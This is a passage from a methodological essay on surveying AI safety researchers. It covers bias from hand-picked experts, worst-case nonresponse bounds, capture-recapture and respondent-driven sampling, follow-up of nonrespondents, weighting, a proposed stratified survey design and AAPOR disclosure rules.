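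The top-ranked area, forecasting which new abilities appear as AI models grow, received only three ratings of importance, all of them 5, and four of tractability. Its promise score was 21.25. At least one person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had given its importance a 3, the score would have fallen to about 19.1 and the area would have tied for fourth place. The score of the sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities in models, is much less sensitive to a single answer because it is based on 16 ratings on each scale.

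O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional, but they call it a strong signal for funders that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. Respondents were mostly rating their own specialties, and each rated about ten areas on average, so it is not surprising that nearly all of them found at least one worth funding.

### The case for hand-picking

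Despite these problems, asking only specialists was reasonable. A typical machine learning researcher may know little about protecting a model's weights from theft, and a thousand guesses would be less informative than the opinions of four people who do the work. Averaging many answers cancels out individual mistakes, but not a misconception that most respondents share.

The argument is strongest when the chosen people have seen something others haven't. Field and colleagues' participants from frontier companies could describe how their employers discuss automated research and allocate scarce computing power. One, who had left such a company, explained that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would give a company a reason to keep its best system for itself. A representative survey of conference authors could show how many of them believe this, but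 it would add little to the explanation.

However, well-informed people often have a stake in the answer. Participants told Field and colleagues that strong believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for AI companies, and sceptics among them pointed out that companies have to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one participant said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being taken for crackpots. An interviewer who hears from only one group may attribute its views to better information when they are an effect of the workplace.

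Reports on small groups are most useful when they explain why participants disagree. Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) presents the differing predictions of eight researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, sets out where participants agreed and disagreed, the assumptions behind their positions, and what new evidence could help settle their disagreements.

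Readers can check an interviewee's reasons without knowing how many people accept them. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months and would reach 40 hours of human work after perhaps five more doublings. That would be around the spring of 2027, and measuring what AI systems can do will test the forecast better than polling other researchers.

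## Methods for measuring and reducing the bias

The bias in a survey of AI safety researchers depends on the opinions of people who did not answer it. A surveyor can calculate how much those opinions could change the results, or go back and collect some of them. Nearly every method for either task works better if the surveyor has a list of the researchers' names.

### Worst-case bounds

Bensinger invited about 117 people in 2021, and the 44 who answered gave a mean of 0.40 for the risk from AI systems that do not do what people intended. Nobody knows what the other 73 would have answered, but their mean must lie between 0 and 1. With r as the response rate,

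lowest possible mean = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × lowest possible mean of nonrespondents

highest possible mean = r × respondents' mean + (1 − r) × highest possible mean of nonrespondents

The mean for all 117 people therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.77. The same calculation produced the range of 13% to 76% given earlier for the summit on existential security. Horowitz and Manski (1995) developed the approach for surveys with missing answers. They point out that when some people don't respond, researchers usually can't determine a population figure without making untestable assumptions, but they can still find limits on it.

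The distance between the limits is the nonresponse rate times the range allowed for the nonrespondents' mean, so only a higher response rate or a stronger assumption can reduce it. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey had a response rate of 56% and a mean of 0.23, which gives limits of 0.13 and 0.57. These limits overlap so much with Bensinger's that, without assumptions, the two surveys do not establish that the people they invited had different means.

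Survey answers put limits on the median for everyone invited only if the response rate exceeds 50%. With 75 answers from 135 people, that median must lie between the eighth-lowest and the eighth-highest answer. With 44 answers from 117 people, it could be anything from 0 to 1.

An assumption about the nonrespondents narrows the range. If the 73 nonrespondents in Bensinger's survey would have averaged between 0.10 and 0.60, the mean for all 117 people lies between 0.21 and 0.52. Manski (2003) stresses in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that data alone never suffice to draw conclusions about a population, so a surveyor has to choose an assumption that readers will accept and state it openly. The range of 0.10 to 0.60 is fairly cautious. MIRI's staff were the most pessimistic group, and at most 12 of them can be among the 73. If those 12 had answered like their colleagues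 and the other 61 like the respondents who named other employers, the nonrespondents' mean would be 0.36, well below the upper limit. The lower limit is less than half the mean among OpenAI's respondents.

Researchers can also use the formula to calculate how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to overturn a conclusion. For the mean of all 117 people Bensinger invited to fall below 0.20, the 73 who did not respond would have to average less than 0.08. A reader who finds that implausible can accept that the invited group saw a risk of at least 20% on average.

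These limits apply only to the people Bensinger invited. For a field of 600 people, his 44 answers would give limits of 0.03 and 0.96.

### Capture–recapture

Calculating limits for a whole field requires knowing its size, but published headcounts depend heavily on guesses about individual employers. Capture–recapture can estimate the size from only two overlapping lists of researchers.

Suppose one list has 300 AI safety researchers, another has 200, and 75 names are on both. The first list then contains 37.5% of the people on the second. If it contains the same share of the whole field, the field has 300 / 0.375 = 800 people:

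estimated size = people on list A × people on list B / people on both

The two lists name 425 different people, so the estimate implies another 375 who are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. This is often false for lists of AI safety researchers. Someone who has completed a MATS fellowship is more likely to post on the Alignment Forum than a professor who studies robustness, so a list of fellows and a list of forum authors share many names. The large overlap makes the lists appear to cover most of the field, so the estimate of the field's size is too low.

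Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, measure the dependence with an odds ratio. It compares the odds of being on list A for people who are on list B with the odds for people who are not. With two lists,

people on neither list = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / on both

An odds ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent and gives the estimate of 375 missing people. An odds ratio of 2 gives 750 missing people and a field of 1,175, and an odds ratio of 3 gives a field of 1,550. The lists contain no information about which odds ratio is right.

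Sun and colleagues applied this to people who inject drugs in Brussels, using data from a fieldwork study, two treatment centres and a shelter, which together had recorded 306 different people. Standard models gave population estimates from 272 to 880, depending on which sources they included and how they modelled the dependence between sources. The lowest estimate, from the fieldwork study and the shelter alone, is smaller than the 306 people already recorded. When they instead assumed only that each pair of sources had an odds ratio between 1 and 3, one of their two methods gave a 95% interval of 429 to 561. Allowing odds ratios up to 10 gave a wider interval, 436 to 1,310.

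Lists that cover different parts of a population cause the opposite error, an overestimate. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example in which each list contains half the population, but people on the second list have only an 18% chance of being on the first. In a population of 1,000, the lists would share 90 names and the estimate would be almost 2,800. Comparing forum authors with the staff of policy institutes could produce this error.

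According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), researchers usually deal with dependence between lists by comparing the lists within groups of similar people, or by collecting more than two lists and modelling how they are related. For AI safety, the first method could mean making separate estimates for company staff, academics and policy researchers. Neither method helps count people who have almost no chance of being on any list.

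The lists should use the same definition of a safety researcher and date from the same month, because the field grows quickly and people leave it. Forum authors who use pseudonyms are hard to match to conference papers, and failing to match ten of the 75 people on both lists would raise the estimate from 800 to 923.

### Respondent-driven sampling

Snowball sampling favours people with many contacts. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced a version meant to reduce this bias, designed for groups that have no sampling frame and whose members may face a threat if they acknowledge membership publicly. AI safety researchers also have no sampling frame, but most do not face such a threat.

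The surveyor starts with a few participants, called seeds, and gives each a small number of coupons, usually three, to pass on to others in the group. Those recruits get coupons as well, and the process repeats for many waves. The surveyor pays people for taking part and for each person they recruit. The limit on coupons stops one well-connected participant from filling the sample with friends.

Each participant also reports how many members of the group they know. The usual correction then counts people in inverse proportion to that number:

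estimate = sum of (answer / number of contacts) / sum of (1 / number of contacts)

Suppose a researcher with 50 contacts puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.50, and one with 10 contacts puts it at 0.10. The plain average is 0.30, but the corrected estimate is 0.17 because the second researcher, who was harder to reach, counts five times as much.

*Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) lists the conditions the method's theory requires. Among other things, participants must recruit at random from their contacts, everyone they choose must take part, acquaintance must be mutual, and people must report their number of contacts accurately. The theory also allows the same person to enter the sample more than once. An AI safety researcher would probably pass a coupon to a colleague who likes discussing risk rather than choosing at random, and might not know whether to count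 someone she has only talked to online. In a field of about a thousand people, many participants would also soon run out of contacts who had not already taken part.

Even when the conditions hold, the estimates are imprecise. Goel and Salganik simulated the method on 85 real social networks, 84 in American schools and one of people at high risk of HIV. The estimates had almost no bias on average, but their variance was typically 5.9 times that of a simple random sample of the same size in the schools, and 11 times in the other network. At 5.9 times the variance, a sample of 200 researchers would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 34. The 95% confidence intervals typically contained the true value only 62% of the time in the schools and 52% in the other network.

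McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, tested the method in a rural Ugandan population of 2,402 male heads of households whose characteristics they already knew. They recruited 927. The sample was similar to the population in most respects but had too few younger and better-off men, and the method's statistical corrections did not fix this. Only 31% to 37% of the corrected estimates were closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones. They advise treating the method as a form of convenience sampling, though possibly a better one than the alternatives.

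Jeffri (2003), in *Changing the Beat*, studied jazz musicians in several American cities using a random sample of union members and a respondent-driven sample. Salganik and Heckathorn compared the results in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*. In San Francisco, 81.6% of the union sample had received radio airplay, but the respondent-driven estimate for all jazz musicians was 31.4%. A survey of staff at well-known AI safety organizations could similarly overstate how successful researchers in the field are.

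The jazz musician data also show how sensitive these corrections are to their inputs. Jeffri estimated that San Francisco had 18,733 jazz musicians by dividing the 1,509 union members by the estimated share of musicians in the union, about 8.1%. Salganik and Heckathorn put that share at 4.0%, which would double the population estimate to about 37,700.

Online recruitment can also stall. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Thunnissen, Buffel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Belgian study that needed 625 men who have sex with men and recruited 193, although it paid €10 for the questionnaire and €5 for each recruit. Of the 38 seeds, four did not take part and 13 took part but invited nobody. Community representatives explained that researchers had surveyed this group too often and that people considered it bad manners to pass on survey links. AI safety researchers also receive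 many surveys, and those at AI companies may be less tempted by €5.

In a field of this size, referrals are more useful for finding names than for calculating averages. A surveyor can ask participants to name researchers who might be missing from her list, check that they qualify, and add them before drawing a random sample.

### Following up nonrespondents

A surveyor with a list can choose some nonrespondents at random and make a much greater effort to reach them. If everyone in this smaller group answers, their mean is an unbiased estimate for all the nonrespondents, and

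corrected mean = r × first-round mean + (1 − r) × follow-up mean

In the earlier example of an invented field of 600 people, 240 responded with a mean of 0.40, and the true mean was 0.28. Suppose the surveyor draws 60 of the 360 nonrespondents and gets answers from 48, with a mean of 0.22. The corrected mean is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.22, or about 0.29, which reduces the error from 0.12 to about 0.01.

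The 12 people who still refuse represent a fifth of the nonrespondents, or 12% of the field. Apart from sampling error, the worst-case range for the mean is therefore 0.12 wide, compared with 0.60 before the follow-up. If only three in 28 had answered, as in Müller and Bostrom's check, the range would still be 0.54 wide. A surveyor should therefore choose a small group of nonrespondents and try hard to get an answer from each, using a personal email, a call, a larger payment and a form with only three questions.

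McCreesh and colleagues used this design to check their sample in Uganda. They drew 300 men at random from those they had not recruited and interviewed 164. The recruits knew 12.1 other household heads on average, but the combined estimate for the whole population was 9.2, so the unrecruited men must have known only about seven.

Following up with nonrespondents corrects for nonresponse bias only among people on the original list. An open call on a forum has no such list, so there are no known nonrespondents to sample.

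### Combining several frames

No single frame covers both a professor who studies robustness and an independent researcher who posts on LessWrong. A survey designer can combine staff lists, author lists, fellowship records and forum profiles, but someone who appears on several lists is more likely to be invited. The simplest solution is to merge the lists and remove duplicates before drawing the sample.

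When the lists have to stay separate, for example because a company will not release its staff directory, the surveyor must work out each person's overall chance of an invitation. If she invites half of a staff list and, independently, a fifth of an author list, someone on both has a 60% chance (1 − 0.5 × 0.8). To correct for the unequal chances, she should count an answer from someone on both lists as about 1.7 people, one from someone only on the staff list as 2, and one from someone only on the author list as 5.

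To calculate these weights, the surveyor needs to know every list that each respondent was on, including the one that produced the invitation. A separate survey link for each channel records how the respondent was invited. To identify the other lists, the surveyor can add a short question about whether the respondent reads the forums, has published at a conference or has attended a safety summit. The surveyor could also use this information to directly test the complaint that forum readers dominate surveys, by comparing respondents who could have come only through a forum with everyone else.

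Comparing frames shows that they differ, but the direction can be hard to predict. In the study of jazz musicians, the share of women in the union sample was about twice the estimated share in San Francisco but lower than the estimate in New York.

### Weighting without agreed shares

The weight of each answer depends on its group:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

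National pollsters get population shares from a census, but the shares for AI safety researchers depend on how the field is defined. Suppose that forum readers gave a mean risk estimate of 0.35 and other researchers gave 0.10. If readers make up half the field, as they might under a narrow definition, the weighted mean is 0.23. If they make up 3%, as they might under a wide one, it is 0.11. The same answers therefore produce different results depending on who counts as a safety researcher. A surveyor can at least publish the mean for each group and the total under several sets of shares.

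Weighting can also make a sample's estimates much less precise. If a group makes up 30% of the field but only three of 125 respondents, each of those three has to count as 12.5 people. By the usual approximation, the weighted sample is then about as precise as 29 equally weighted answers.

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no respondents, because there are no answers to weight. If nobody in China answered, the surveyor could combine researchers there with those in the rest of Asia, but this assumes the two groups agree. Excluding China from the target population and saying so is more honest. A language model could generate the missing answers, but AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to identify such cases as artificial and does not let them call AI-generated data a survey.

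### A feasible design

The best available design for a field of one to several thousand people combines a list of those people with a random sample and a follow-up. Compiling the list takes the most work. The surveyor would collect names from team pages, recent safety papers, fellowship records, forum profiles and event programmes, and ask people in each part of the field to suggest others. She would also record each person's employer, publications, fellowships and, later, the share of working time spent on safety, so that readers could recalculate the results under their own definition of the field.

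The table sketches a plan for a roster of 2,500, divided into groups (strata) from which the surveyor draws separate random samples. All the figures are planning assumptions.

| Group | On the roster | Invited | First-round answers | Chosen for follow-up | Follow-up answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at frontier AI companies | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 28 |
| Technical staff at nonprofits and public institutes | 500 | 200 | 120 | 30 | 21 |
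| University researchers | 800 | 300 | 120 | 60 | 42 |
| Governance and policy researchers | 500 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 28 |
| Independent researchers | 300 | 150 | 90 | 20 | 14 |
| Total | 2,500 | 1,050 | 510 | 190 | 133 |

If the plan met these targets, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 5 percentage points for the whole roster and 10 to 12 points for each group. People who never answered would represent about 15% of the roster, so the worst-case range would be 15 points wide before sampling error. Inviting all 2,500 people would reduce the sampling error, but each person would get less follow-up, and the next survey would have to rely on people who had already been invited to this one.

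The first-round target of 49% is far above the response rates in surveys of conference authors, though Clarke, Carlier and Schuett exceeded it. University researchers would probably be the hardest group to get answers from. If only 20% of them answered in the first round, the surveyor would need a larger follow-up with them.

Companies are the other weak point, since team pages omit many staff. As proposed earlier, each company could draw a random sample from its staff directory. This would solve the problem if the company also reported how many safety staff it had drawn from. If a company refused, the surveyor would have to rely on publicly listed names and report the gap in coverage.

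Checking 5,000 candidate names at three minutes each would take 250 hours, and spending 45 minutes on each person in the follow-up would take another 140. Writing and testing the questions would add 100 hours, bringing the total to about three months of work for one person. Paying $50 for each first-round answer and $100 for each follow-up answer would cost $38,800.

Surveyors could also run an open link alongside the random sample and keep its results separate. The link would let people missing from the roster come forward and would provide a rough check on the roster's coverage. If 80 of 100 eligible volunteers were already on the roster, the estimated size of the field would be about 3,100 people. This estimate would probably be too low, because people who see such links are also easier to find when compiling a roster.

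### What to disclose

Most surveys of AI safety researchers will fall short of this design, but their organizers can still publish enough for readers to judge the sample. AAPOR asks researchers to release the following with their results:

- who paid for the survey and who conducted it
- the exact questions, and any earlier material likely to have influenced the answers
- the rules that define the population, and whether the sample was a probability sample
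- the frame or recruitment channels and, for a probability sample, any part of the population that the frame does not cover
- how the researchers contacted people, and whether they offered payment
- the dates, and the number of human responses from each frame
- how they calculated the weights and where the population shares came from, or a statement that they did not weight the data
- checks for bots, duplicate entries and false identities
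- what they used AI for, and how people checked its output

Within 30 days of a request, researchers should also provide the number of respondents behind each subgroup result and a record of what happened to each invitation, so that others can calculate a response rate. For a nonprobability sample, AAPOR calls this a participation rate.

These rules would have filled several gaps in the surveys described earlier. Bo and colleagues would have reported how many respondents came through each route, and the summit's organizers would have had to mention the reading list. Readers of Field's 2025 survey could have asked how many safety researchers each average was based on instead of inferring the number from the decimals.

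AAPOR also expects researchers to share their data, with identifying details removed, within about a year of publishing. In a small field, this can conflict with its rule against releasing anything that could identify a participant, including with the help of AI tools. Colleagues could recognize someone by an unusual estimate, and a language model could identify someone by comparing their written comments with their forum posts. Organizers can publish totals only for groups of at least ten people, omit the written comments, and let an independent reviewer check the full data under a confidentiality agreement.
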